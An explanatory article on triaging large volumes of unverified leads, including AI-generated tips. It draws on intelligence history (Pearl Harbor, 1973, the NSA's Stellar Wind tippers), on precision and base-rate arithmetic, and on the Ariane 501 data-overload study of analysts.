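# How analysts can handle large numbers of plausible but unverified AI-generated leads

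## Unverified leads, triage and what AI generation changes

A lead is a report or flag suggesting that something may be true and worth checking. Intelligence analysts, police detectives and software security teams all work from leads, and they often receive more than they can check. They triage them, quickly sorting them into those to check now, later or not at all. Triage may take seconds and determines which leads anyone will look into, but it doesn't establish whether a lead is true. That requires a check, which takes longer.

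A language model can write a detailed tip in seconds, so good writing no longer shows that somebody did the work. Checking that tip may still take a phone call, a records search or a second look at a photograph. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider version of this imbalance, in which information was hard to get just after the Cold War but is now easy to get and hard to process.

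### From raw report to assessment

The Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative's *Tips and Leads Issue Paper* (2007), which advisers to the US Justice Department wrote for state, local and tribal police, defines a tip or lead as an uncorroborated report that alleges or indicates possible criminal activity. Such a report might be worthless, or it might be extremely valuable "if time and resources are available to determine its meaning". Most of the difficulty in handling leads comes from a shortage of that time and those resources.

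A patrol officer, a call-taker or a tip line receives the raw report. Staff at the receiving agency then assess how sensitive it is and how much confidence it deserves, and try to validate or refute it. Often they can do neither. The Initiative advised agencies to store these leads apart from other information, label each one, for example as "undetermined/unresolved" or "cleared/unfounded", and keep the cleared ones for less time. Analysts can then compare the lead with others, often at a fusion center, an office that pools reports from several agencies. The Initiative warned against putting uncorroborated leads into regular bulletins but allowed agencies to pass on credible signs of imminent danger.

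The effort spent on a lead rises in stages. The Initiative offered the Attorney General's 2002 guidelines for the FBI as one model. Under them, an agent began with a "prompt" and "extremely limited" check of the initial lead. If that turned up enough, the agent could open a preliminary inquiry, which needed a supervisor's approval and a written record. The inquiry had to be completed within 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions before headquarters had to approve any more. A full investigation needed facts that reasonably indicated a federal crime. An agent who found too little along the way had to stop at once and record the closing. Staff at the Georgia Information Sharing and Analysis Center also called the officers who had sent in tips and told them the result, even when it was negative. People who hear what became of their tips may send better ones. For threats to life, the Bureau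 of Justice Assistance's *Tips and Leads and Threats to Life* (2023) outlines a separate reporting process built around quick vetting.

Intelligence agencies divide the work along similar lines. *AI and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation. Policymakers delegate their "senses" to people who recruit sources, photograph missile sites and intercept messages, and their "sense-making" to those who process what comes back. The end product is an assessment, a judgment for a decision-maker about what many reports support. To help the reader of an assessment, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, calls for a descriptor of each source. The person doing triage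 at the start of the process may have no such descriptor.

### Three kinds of AI-generated lead

An AI-generated lead is one that an AI system found or wrote, no matter who passes it on. It may be an item that a model flagged in collected data, a tip that a person wrote with a model, or a finding by an agent that searched on its own. The type of lead strongly affects how much an analyst can learn about its origin.

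Flags on collected data have been around longest. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, uses a system called Maven to pick out objects in images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits it with "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real-time". An analyst who gets such a flag knows which system raised it and can usually open the image. NGA also labels its fully automated products. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a matrix showing whether a machine had analysed the image or only distributed the product.

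An analyst cannot tell from the flag alone why the model chose that image, or how often it errs on images like it. An error rate measured on clear desert photographs may mean little for a cloudy port. The December 2024 revision of Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 requires US intelligence analysts who cite an AI tool to document it. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that, for a vision model, a reader needs to know the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold (the score above which the analyst accepted a match). Under the standard, agencies should also minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to Federal News Network.

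Analysts can see much less when the flag comes from another organisation. In a New Mexico lawsuit, officers who investigate crimes against children testified that most alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence, as Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* reported in February 2026. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* adds that some tips pointed to a possible crime, but the images, videos or text needed to confirm it or rule it out were missing or redacted. This is testimony from one side, not a measured error rate, but it shows that investigators can know which company sent a lead and still be unable to check it.

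When a person uses a model to write a tip, the analyst sees a name or an account and a finished text, but not how much the sender witnessed. A dock worker who asked a chatbot to tidy up rough notes and a prankster who asked it for a convincing accusation may submit very similar pages. Disclosing the use of AI would help, and Standard 206-01 has a format for it. Babel Street, a data vendor, quotes the standard's example of a citation, which names the AI platform and gives the full prompt. But the duty to disclose applies to intelligence staff, not to members of the public, and a fabricator has every reason to conceal the use of a model.

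Detection software doesn't solve this either. *You Can’t Spell PAI Without AI* (2025), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal by Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College, warns that existing tools can mistake real photographs for fakes. Ihme adds that AI-generated accounts pose as journalists and open-source analysts, often with a verification badge on X. The sender's apparent identity is therefore weak evidence too. Because honest people also use chatbots, an analyst will usually learn more by asking the sender what they saw, when, and what they can hand over than by trying to work out whether a model wrote the text.

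The closest public example to an AI-generated lead in intelligence work is a finished report. In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as produced without human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis expects analysts eventually to run teams of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps, such as searches, without a person directing each one. The CIA also plans for AI assistants to verify findings, with humans keeping the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

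An agent can leave the fullest record. If the analyst's own organisation ran the agent and kept the logs, the analyst can read the prompt, the model version, every query and every page the agent opened. But even a complete log doesn't show the searches that a careful person would have run and the agent didn't, and it may not show whether a page the agent relied on came from another model. When a stranger's agent produces the lead, the analyst receives only the text, perhaps under a human name, and can't distinguish it from a tip that someone wrote with a chatbot.

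Commercial data feeds blur the categories further. A vendor may combine posts from several networks, add estimated locations and sentiment scores, and sell the result as a single stream. Pangea Research notes that under Standard 206-01, when a provider isn't the original source, the citation should give the data's owner or creator, where the data is held and any changes made to it. But an analyst can only record what the vendor discloses.

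### A team with 2,000 leads a day

Suppose a team receives 2,000 leads a day, and 1% of them are real, meaning that what they allege is true. This 1% is the base rate, and it means 20 leads are real and 1,980 are false. The team has twelve analysts who each spend six hours a day on checks. Each check takes 20 minutes, so the team can check 216 leads a day. If the analysts choose leads at random, those 216 will include about two of the 20 real ones.

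A figure of about 1% has some support from Stellar Wind, the programme under which the US National Security Agency collected data on Americans' calls and emails without court warrants after September 2001. The FBI sampled the programme's tips and found that 1.2% had made a "significant contribution", which meant identifying a terrorist, deporting a terrorism suspect or developing an informant, according to Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless*. Techdirt dates the tips to 2001–2004, while Gant News gives 2001–2005. A later FBI review of leads from the programme's wiretaps found none useful, although FBI officials still called the programme useful. Because the 1.2% counts only tips that made a significant contribution, the share of accurate tips may have been higher. This is also one programme from twenty years ago, so its rate may not apply to other queues.

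Now add a filter, which could be a model, a set of rules or a junior analyst skimming titles. Two measures describe how well it works. Recall is the share of real leads that the filter marks as real. Precision is the share of leads marked as real that are real. Say the filter flags 90% of real leads and wrongly flags 5% of false ones. It passes 18 real leads and 99 false ones, 117 in all, so its precision is about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-flag rate *f*:

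$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times r}{b \times r + (1-b) \times f}$$

People tend to find the 15% surprising. The filter passes only one false lead in twenty, but most of the leads it passes are false because there are 99 false leads for every real one. The next table varies the false-flag rate and holds recall at 90%, on the assumption that checks are always correct and that the team picks leads at random when the filter passes more than it can check.

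| False-flag rate | Leads passed | Real leads among them | Precision | Real leads found with 216 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | about 2 |
| 5% | 117 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| 10% | 216 | 18 | 8% | 18 |
| 20% | 414 | 18 | 4% | about 9 |

As the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 10%, the team loses only spare time, going from 99 unused checks to none. Above 10%, false leads start to crowd out real ones. At 20%, the filter still has a recall of 90%, but the team finds fewer than half of the day's real leads because about nine that pass the filter go unchecked. Even a filter this poor can be well worth having, since the team still finds about four times as many real leads as it would without one.

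Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026), an opinion piece by the former intelligence analyst Jared Martin, proposes this sort of arrangement, in which AI screens the incoming leads and passes only those above a preset relevance threshold to a person. Martin doesn't say where to set the threshold, which is the hard part. Lowering it would recover some of the two real leads that the filter rejects each day, but it would also let through more false ones, and the team can handle only a limited number.

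AI generation can worsen this arithmetic in two ways, by adding false leads and by making them harder to filter out. Suppose another 2,000 leads a day start arriving, all of them false and most of them written with chatbots. The base rate halves to 0.5%. The filter still wrongly passes 5% of false leads, but it now passes 217 leads in total, one more than the team can check, so the team has no spare time left. If the new leads also read better than the old ones, and the filter wrongly passes 20% of them, it passes 517 leads in total, and the team finds seven or eight of the 20 real ones.

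The fixed 20 minutes per check may also be too low. Ihme claims, without giving measurements, that false information takes at least as many resources to manage as credible information, and often more. If the average check took 30 minutes, the team could do 144 a day instead of 216.

### True leads that still go nowhere

The example assumes that every lead is either real or false, and that a check ends when the analyst knows which. In practice, a real lead may not be worth acting on, or it may be worth acting on but require more than the team can do. Managers who treat false leads and both of these cases as a single problem of "too many bad leads" are likely to choose the wrong fix.

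Filters, entry rules and quicker checks can reduce false leads, but trivial leads need a different remedy. According to Briefly, some of the Meta tips contained information that was not criminal. Such a tip may be accurate, so a system that got better at recognising accurate statements would still send it. The people who receive the tips have to tell whoever runs the system what they can use.

More accurate leads can make a shortage of capacity worse. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Meta acknowledged that in many countries, reports to the CyberTipline (the US reporting line for online child exploitation) can arrive faster than police can assess and act on them. Meta responded with Project Boost, a training programme for the authorities. In the invented team, the 5% filter yields 18 confirmed leads a day. If each takes one analyst a full day to follow up, the twelve analysts can pursue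 only twelve, leaving nobody to check the next day's queue. The team needs more people, another agency to take some cases, or a manager willing to decide openly which true leads not to pursue.

Neither of the example labels from 2007, "undetermined/unresolved" and "cleared/unfounded", fits a lead that an analyst confirmed but had no time to pursue. If the team files such a lead under either one, its records will make a shortage of investigators look like a shortage of good leads.

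## What past warning failures show about too many reports

The historical evidence only partly supports the idea that officials miss attacks because they receive too many reports. After a surprise attack, investigators often find a report that should have raised the alarm and conclude that it got lost among hundreds of others. But at Pearl Harbor, in Israel in 1973 and in the FBI's handling of telephone leads after September 2001, delay, secrecy and wrong assumptions did at least as much damage as the number of reports. If too many reports do cause officials to miss attacks, a flood of AI-generated leads is dangerous even when each one is easy to dismiss.

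### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for more than a year, and they called the product Magic. Several of the messages now look like obvious warnings. On 24 September, the foreign ministry in Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. On 22 November, it told its ambassadors in Washington to finish their negotiations by the 29th, after which things would happen "automatically". In early December, it ordered embassies to destroy their codes. It then told the ambassadors to deliver Japan's last note at 1 p.m. on 7 December, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, less than half an hour before the attack.

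Couriers carried translations of these messages in locked pouches to a small group in Washington, waited while the recipients read them, and took them away, so it was hard to compare September's message with December's. Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, who commanded the navy and army forces in Hawaii, had no regular access to Magic.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of the warning failure before the attack. Wohlstetter, a RAND researcher, used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular enemy action and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She argued that Washington had plenty of signals, but officials couldn't tell them from the noise until after the attack. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her case that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that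 earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert.

The September message illustrates her argument. In hindsight, its request for a plan of the ships in the harbour looks like preparation for bombing. But when the translation reached Washington in October 1941, officers were also reading Japanese requests for ship movements at other ports. Some took the Honolulu request as a sign that Japanese intelligence was thorough, or that it wanted shorter reports, and nobody sent it to Kimmel or Short.

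Washington did send warnings. On 27 November the navy sent Kimmel a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. The army warned Short separately. Short expected sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

Noise explains fairly well how the September message was read, but it doesn't explain everything. On 2 December, Tokyo asked the consul whether there were balloons above Pearl Harbor and whether nets protected the warships. American stations intercepted this message too, but translators didn't finish it until after the attack. On the morning of the 7th, General George Marshall sent Hawaii a last warning by commercial telegraph because the army's radio link was down, and it arrived after the bombing. Both failures were delays, and fewer reports would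 have helped only with the first.

Some failures also happened after analysts had read the reports. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling listed causes of surprise that included procrastination, internal disagreement, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He added that people tend not to act until they are sure, which is usually too late. Any of these problems can prevent a timely response even when an analyst has picked the right lead from thousands.

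### Israel, 1973

In April and May 1973, Israeli intelligence received reports that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less willing to take the risk, and the army went on heightened alert, code-named Blue-White, until August. The army called up some reservists, brought forward the formation of new units and prepared both fronts. No attack came during the alert. Accounts differ on how many reservists the army called up. A commonly cited cost of the alert is about $10 million.

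The autumn reports were at least as alarming. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. On 1 and 3 October, a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that an Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for an offensive, but his superior didn't pass the papers up. Aerial photographs on 4 October showed an exceptional Egyptian build-up, and Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria. Zeira's staff had an innocent explanation for most of this. They thought the Egyptians were holding an exercise and the Syrians feared an Israeli strike, after Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September.

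On 5 October the army put its regular forces on high alert but did not mobilise the reserves that Israel's defence depended on. The government ordered a large mobilisation only the next morning, after a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would start that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m.

Many people think the false alarm in May made Israel slow to respond in October, and it plausibly did. Zeira had been right in May, which gave his reassurances more weight, and Elazar had just seen an expensive alert end without an attack. But the false alarm can't explain why Zeira misjudged the October reports, since he had given the same answer in May before it happened. His staff believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the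 failure for the Israeli government, put much of the blame on this theory.

The May alarm may not have been false, since historians disagree about whether President Anwar Sadat planned to attack that spring and postponed, or never intended to. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the alarm made it harder to overrule a judgment that Zeira would have reached anyway. It is also unclear whether Israel had too many reports. Israel had a theory that could explain nearly all of them, and more photographs of troops would have been just as consistent with an exercise.

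### The NSA's telephone leads after 2001

The closest precedent for a flood of AI-generated leads is Stellar Wind, the surveillance programme behind the 1.2% figure in the example of the team with 2,000 leads a day. Among other things, the NSA collected metadata, meaning records of which phone numbers and e-mail addresses had contacted each other. Its analysts took a number they associated with terrorism, searched for numbers in contact with it, and sent American ones to the FBI, which called these leads "tippers". Software found the connections, so producing a lead took far less work than checking it. Unlike a chatbot's tip, which supplies plenty of detail, some of it perhaps invented, a tipper often gave agents little more than a number.

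The fullest public account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The government released a redacted version in 2015, along with a joint report by five inspectors general, after a lawsuit by the New York Times, according to PBS's *US releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report*. The government redacted the total number of tippers. The best available indication of the volume is a January 2006 New York Times report, in which current and former officials said that hundreds of agents had been checking thousands of tips a month. Of the tippers that the FBI later sampled, about 88% were telephone numbers and the rest were e-mail addresses.

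At first, two analysts at FBI headquarters did most of the work on tippers from the NSA. For each tipper, they searched FBI databases and public records, wrote a message that concealed the NSA's role, and sent it to the field office that covered the area. When one analyst left in February 2002, the other did the job alone for about a year. She told the inspector general that her hours were "ridiculous" but that the process worked well.

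Headquarters put one of three labels on each lead. An "Action" lead required the field office to investigate, a "Discretionary" lead left the choice to the office, and a "For Information" lead required nothing. In the first months, when officials feared a second attack, headquarters sent out most tippers as Action leads. The NSA ranked tippers by the strength of their connection to terrorism, but the FBI's labels didn't follow the ranking closely. From 2001 to early 2006, the NSA gave only 5% of the metadata leads what appears to have been its top rank (the name is redacted). In Detroit and Seattle, the two offices that the inspector general examined, about half of all leads were Action leads. Agents therefore had to investigate many numbers that the NSA considered weak.

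From October 2003, an Action lead called for a "threat assessment". An agent searched FBI, public and commercial databases for the phone number, asked state and local agencies to do the same, and sometimes interviewed the subscriber. In most cases, the agent reported no connection to terrorism and closed the lead. None of the agents the inspector general interviewed about this work could recall opening an investigation because of such a lead.

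Several Seattle interviews show how a correct lead could still be useless. The foreign calls had come from prepaid phones in local shops, used by people who had no telephone at home. A suspected terrorist may well have used the same phone, as the NSA believed, but so had people calling their relatives in Seattle. The NSA's software had correctly linked the two numbers, but it couldn't identify who had made the calls.

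The agents complained mainly that they were given too little information. To judge how urgent a number was, one supervisor wanted to know who else had access to the foreign phone, how many calls there had been and how long they lasted. The NSA withheld most such details to protect its methods. Agents who called headquarters for more heard only that the source was sensitive and reliable. If the NSA found a new foreign contact for a number an agent already knew, the analysts weren't allowed to mention the contact, so the agent would assume that headquarters was sending back the FBI's own material.

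The NSA had little reason to hold leads back. One witness told the inspector general that the agency didn't want to defend a decision not to pass on a number that might have prevented the next attack. Passing it on moved that risk to the FBI, whose headquarters then moved it to the field offices. One field supervisor complained that this made the offices "insurance carriers", responsible for every lead however thin. People who run AI systems that produce leads face the same temptation, because sending everything protects them and leaves the checking to someone else.

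The FBI tried to make the NSA's tippers more useful to its field offices. In September 2002, an agent who had received tippers in Chicago and thought them "stupid" took over the headquarters unit that handled them. He sent an agent to the NSA to explain what field offices needed and what FBI rules allowed them to do, and he told the inspector general that the reports improved. By February 2003, a small FBI team was permanently based at the NSA. In July, headquarters began obtaining subscribers' names itself, so that field offices would at least know whose number they had. Until then, agents had often opened an investigation just to get the name and closed it soon afterwards.

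Feedback was slower to improve. The NSA complained that it rarely heard what happened to its leads, and one unit chief at headquarters recalled that field offices said little beyond "You're sending us garbage". Headquarters didn't require offices to report their results until October 2004, three years into the programme. Before then, the NSA had no reliable way to learn which kinds of connection were worth sending.

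In January 2006, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week reviewing a random sample of the tippers received from the start of the programme through 2005. They counted a tipper as "significant" only if it had exposed a terrorist, got a suspect deported or produced an informant. A second analyst checked each positive finding, and the unit chief made the final decision. About 1.2% of the tippers in the sample were judged significant.

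This figure is less reliable than it looks. Headquarters had filtered out 28% of the sampled tippers as too weak to send on, and field offices had reported no result for another 22%. The analysts counted both groups as not significant, although they had no investigative result for either. Without that half of the sample, the share would have been about 2.4%. The analysts also didn't count tippers that only led an office to open an investigation, and they largely missed the Discretionary leads, on which offices didn't have to report. However, at least one of the "significant" tippers gave a field office information it already had. The evidence suggests that one or two leads in a hundred made a large, documented difference, and that an unknown number helped in smaller ways.

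The FBI then reviewed all the e-mail tippers from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that met the standard, although many of the related investigations were still open. The tippers came from e-mail metadata, not from wiretaps as some press accounts say. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) noted that, apart from the FBI, the agencies had no systematic way to track how they used the programme's reports, so there are no comparable figures from the CIA.

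Officials drew different conclusions from these results. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said that after September 11 his philosophy was "no lead goes unaddressed", and that he wouldn't judge a programme by its percentage of hits. He had a point, since one prevented attack could justify many wasted interviews. But a hit rate also leaves out what the agents could have done with the time, and the harm done when the FBI collects personal details about people with no link to terrorism. The inspector general concluded that the programme had value in some cases but generally played a limited role in counterterrorism. He recommended that the FBI regularly reconsider whether to investigate every lead from the court-supervised programme that had replaced it.

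A later phone-records programme, which Congress authorised in 2015, produced even less. The NSA spent $100 million on it and got two unique FBI leads before shutting it down, according to the Washington Examiner's *NSA spent $100M on phone surveillance program*.

Stellar Wind is good evidence that checking many weak leads takes a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that such leads cause analysts to miss real ones, because nobody has shown that an attack got through while agents were busy checking phone numbers.

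### Critics of the noise explanation

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are unavoidable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and decision-makers have to interpret it using beliefs that work most of the time. Every remedy also has drawbacks. If an agency lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, it will catch more attacks but raise more false alarms, and officials will start to discount its warnings. If it raises the threshold to protect its credibility, it will miss more attacks. Reforms made after a disaster also tend to weaken over time.

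In Betts's view, more leads mainly give an agency more chances to be both right and wrong. They don't remove the trade-off, and a lead can still fail after it reaches the right person. Betts also cautions that failures are much easier to see than successes, because an enemy who notices that the other side is ready may call off the attack, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. His argument is hard to refute, since almost any failure is consistent with it, and it gives a manager little help in deciding whether a particular failure was unavoidable.

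Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that officials before Pearl Harbor had general warnings but lacked specific ones. None of the Magic messages (decrypted Japanese diplomatic traffic) they had read named Pearl Harbor as a target. Six months later, navy codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway and roughly when, so Admiral Chester Nimitz had carriers waiting. Dahl concludes that preventing an attack requires precise, tactical warning and a decision-maker willing to listen.

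The difference between Wohlstetter and Dahl is easier to see with some arithmetic. The strength of a report depends on how much likelier it is to arrive if an attack is coming than if it isn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 99. A vague report that doubles the odds raises the chance to about 2%. A specific report that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises it to about 91%. Ten vague reports also raise it to about 91%, but only if they are independent of each other, because doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 1,024. Ten copies of one rumour still raise it to only about 2%. If ten other independent reports each halve the odds, the ten vague reports are cancelled out and the chance returns to 1%.

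Wohlstetter assumes that the vague signals would have added up to a warning if someone had brought them together and ignored the noise. Dahl doubts that officials can do this in practice. He expects specific leads to help, but vague ones to make little difference, however many there are. Stellar Wind fits his prediction quite well, because it produced thousands of phone numbers that were one or two calls away from a suspect, and these rarely gave agents anything definite to act on.

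The Cuban missile crisis, which *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares with the 1941 attack, also supports Dahl. Refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba for months, and most of the reports were wrong or described anti-aircraft weapons. A few described unusually long trailers near San Cristóbal. These reports helped direct a U-2 spy plane there on 14 October 1962, and its photographs confirmed the missiles' presence. Analysts had many bad reports to sort through, but they also had a lead specific enough to check and a quick way to check it.

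Dahl's account has exceptions. The FBI mishandled specific tips about the man who later attacked a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, so precision doesn't guarantee action. Specific claims can also be false. Curveball, an Iraqi source, misled US analysts with a detailed account of mobile weapons laboratories, even though there was no flood of reports. AI makes this problem worse because a chatbot can add a street address and a time of day to an invented plot with little effort. Details that are so easy to invent are about as likely to appear in a false lead as in a true one. A specific lead now deserves extra weight mainly when an analyst can check the details.

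Research on hindsight also gives reason to doubt the case histories themselves. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an outcome, not always the true one, and asked everyone how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, many remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

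Investigators who read the September 1941 message today already know how the war ended. This hindsight weakens the arguments of both Wohlstetter's critics and her defenders, because the true signals may have been much harder to recognise at the time than either group can now appreciate. Wohlstetter recognised this problem and took care to describe the noise as well as the signals.

Hindsight bias also implies that inquiries will become harsher as leads multiply. The hypothetical team with 2,000 leads a day can check 216, so about 650,000 go unchecked each year. After almost any serious attack, someone who searches them will probably find a few that seem to have predicted it. To judge fairly whether the team should have acted, an investigator would also have to count the leads that looked just as alarming on the same day and came to nothing.

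## What experiments show about analysts under overload

Hindsight makes it hard to judge how much the volume of reports contributed to a warning failure. In an experiment, researchers can give analysts a question with a known answer and observe which reports they open, which they skip and where their mistakes begin. Few researchers have done this with working intelligence analysts, and the most detailed public study observed only ten.

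*Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) defines data overload as a condition in which someone, even with the help of tools and colleagues, finds it extremely hard to pick out, assemble and make sense of the few significant items in a vast body of data. A large number of reports isn't enough to meet this definition, because an analyst who knows which nine of 2,000 reports to read has little difficulty.

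### The Ariane 501 study

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and blew itself up about 30 seconds after lift-off, destroying the four Cluster scientific satellites. European engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and a figure for horizontal speed grew too large for the software to handle. The main and backup guidance units both shut down and sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's control system treated as steering commands. The engine nozzles swivelled abnormally, and the rocket began to break up.

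Patterson and colleagues asked ten analysts at a US intelligence agency to find out when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were. According to a longer report on the same study, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), managers had picked these analysts as among the best in their divisions. They had 7 to 30 years' experience. Three already knew some details of the accident, but none knew enough to give a briefing without research.

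Each analyst had a session of three to four hours, a database of about 2,000 articles, and software that searched for keywords and listed the results by title and date. The analysts thought aloud while two researchers watched, and finished with a spoken briefing. The researchers left two analysts out of the results. One had worked on a different satellite failure. The other, who always compared documents side by side on paper, didn't finish the task because the printer was broken.

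About 60% of the articles dealt with the accident, 35% gave background, and 5% were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. The researchers judged nine articles especially good. These were detailed and came from credible sources. One was the official inquiry's findings, released in July 1996, and the other eight were published later. The analysts therefore had to find the best of many relevant reports, while a team with a queue of tips also has to reject the false ones, which make up a large majority.

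All eight analysts searched in much the same way. They typed in a few words, often taken from the question, and most added more until the list of results looked short enough to browse. The final lists held between 22 and 419 articles. Each analyst opened between 4 and 29 of these and relied heavily on one to four. None of them opened all nine of the best articles.

The researchers then compared the four analysts who relied on at least one of the best nine with the four who relied on none. They scored the briefings by checking 20 items, such as the date and cause of the accident.

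| Analyst | Relied on any of the best nine? | Minutes | Articles in final search | Articles opened | Best nine opened | Accurate statements | Inaccurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 24 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | No | 32 | 184 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | No | 27 | 194 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 44 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 73 | 161 | 29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 68 | 169 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
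| 5 | Yes | 96 | 419 | 28 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 73 | 66 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The four analysts who relied on the best articles spent an average of 78 minutes, opened 22 articles and made no inaccurate statements. The other four averaged 32 minutes, 7 articles and 1.5 inaccurate statements. The first group took longer because they opened more articles. They spent about 3.6 minutes of the session per article opened, compared with 4.5 for the second group.

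The quicker analysts also made nearly as many accurate statements, averaging 7.5 against the slower group's 9. (The 2001 paper gives 11 for the slower group, but its own figures average 9.) Analyst 6's briefing contained 11 accurate statements and 3 false ones, so anyone who checked a few of them could easily have concluded that the whole briefing was sound.

Better searching would not have helped Analysts 6 and 8, whose final lists already contained seven and eight of the nine best articles, respectively. Analyst 6 opened two of these and relied on neither, while Analyst 8 opened none. They chose articles by title and date, from which they could tell little about quality. For example, "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little information, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was one of the best articles.

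An experienced reader could misjudge an article even after opening it. Analyst 5, with 17 years' experience, called an article of 6 June "remarkably good" and relied on it. The researchers use the same article as an example of a poor one, because it appeared two days after the accident and contained errors. In the study's text, all three of this analyst's main articles are among the best nine, but in its tables only one is.

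### Why the slower analysts did better

Patterson and colleagues think the slower analysts did better because they were more persistent. They examined nine other explanations, including search skill, years of experience and prior knowledge of the accident, and found little support for any of them. But with only four people in each group, they could have missed quite a large difference between the groups. Two of the three analysts who knew most about the accident beforehand were in the slower group, and that knowledge may have helped them.

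The analysts chose how long to work, so the study can't show that an extra 45 minutes would have made the quicker four more accurate. Careful people may both read more and make fewer statements they are unsure of. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an analyst who finds a long, detailed article has more to read and follow up. Analyst 8 was an exception to the whole pattern, making nine accurate statements and no false ones in 27 minutes without opening any of the best articles.

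The evidence for this difference is also weak. Of the 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, five put all three analysts who made mistakes in the quicker group, so chance alone would produce this result about 7% of the time. The 1999 report gives 3%, from a rank test, but warns readers to treat all its statistics as suggestive. It also attributes a false statement about the satellites to Analyst 7, one of the slower four, although its summary table and the 2001 paper count no such mistakes for that analyst. Counting that statement would weaken the contrast between the groups further.

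Even if persistence does explain the result, it would reduce the number of leads a team could check. If each check took 78 minutes, the hypothetical team of twelve analysts could do about 55 checks a day instead of 216. Few leads need as much reading as a rocket accident, but a manager who wants more thorough checks has to accept fewer of them or hire more people.

None of the eight used the whole session, so they must have decided they had enough information. Analyst 9 stopped after opening four articles, the most important from the day after the launch. He blamed a steering problem and never mentioned software. He rated his confidence 3 out of 5 and said a second independent source would raise it to 4. Analyst 6 stopped because the remaining titles suggested that nobody would have "any different opinions". Several articles still on the list would have corrected the briefing.

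### Where the mistakes came from

The researchers traced the false statements back through the recordings and found three sources.

Some errors came from assumptions that the analysts made to fill gaps. Analyst 3 said that insurance would cover the lost satellites. This was a reasonable guess, because owners often insure satellites, but nobody had insured Cluster, a one-off scientific design on a rocket's first flight. Assumptions could also be useful. Analyst 4 assumed that the rocket had been carrying something and looked for what it was, whereas Analyst 3 put his assumption in the briefing.

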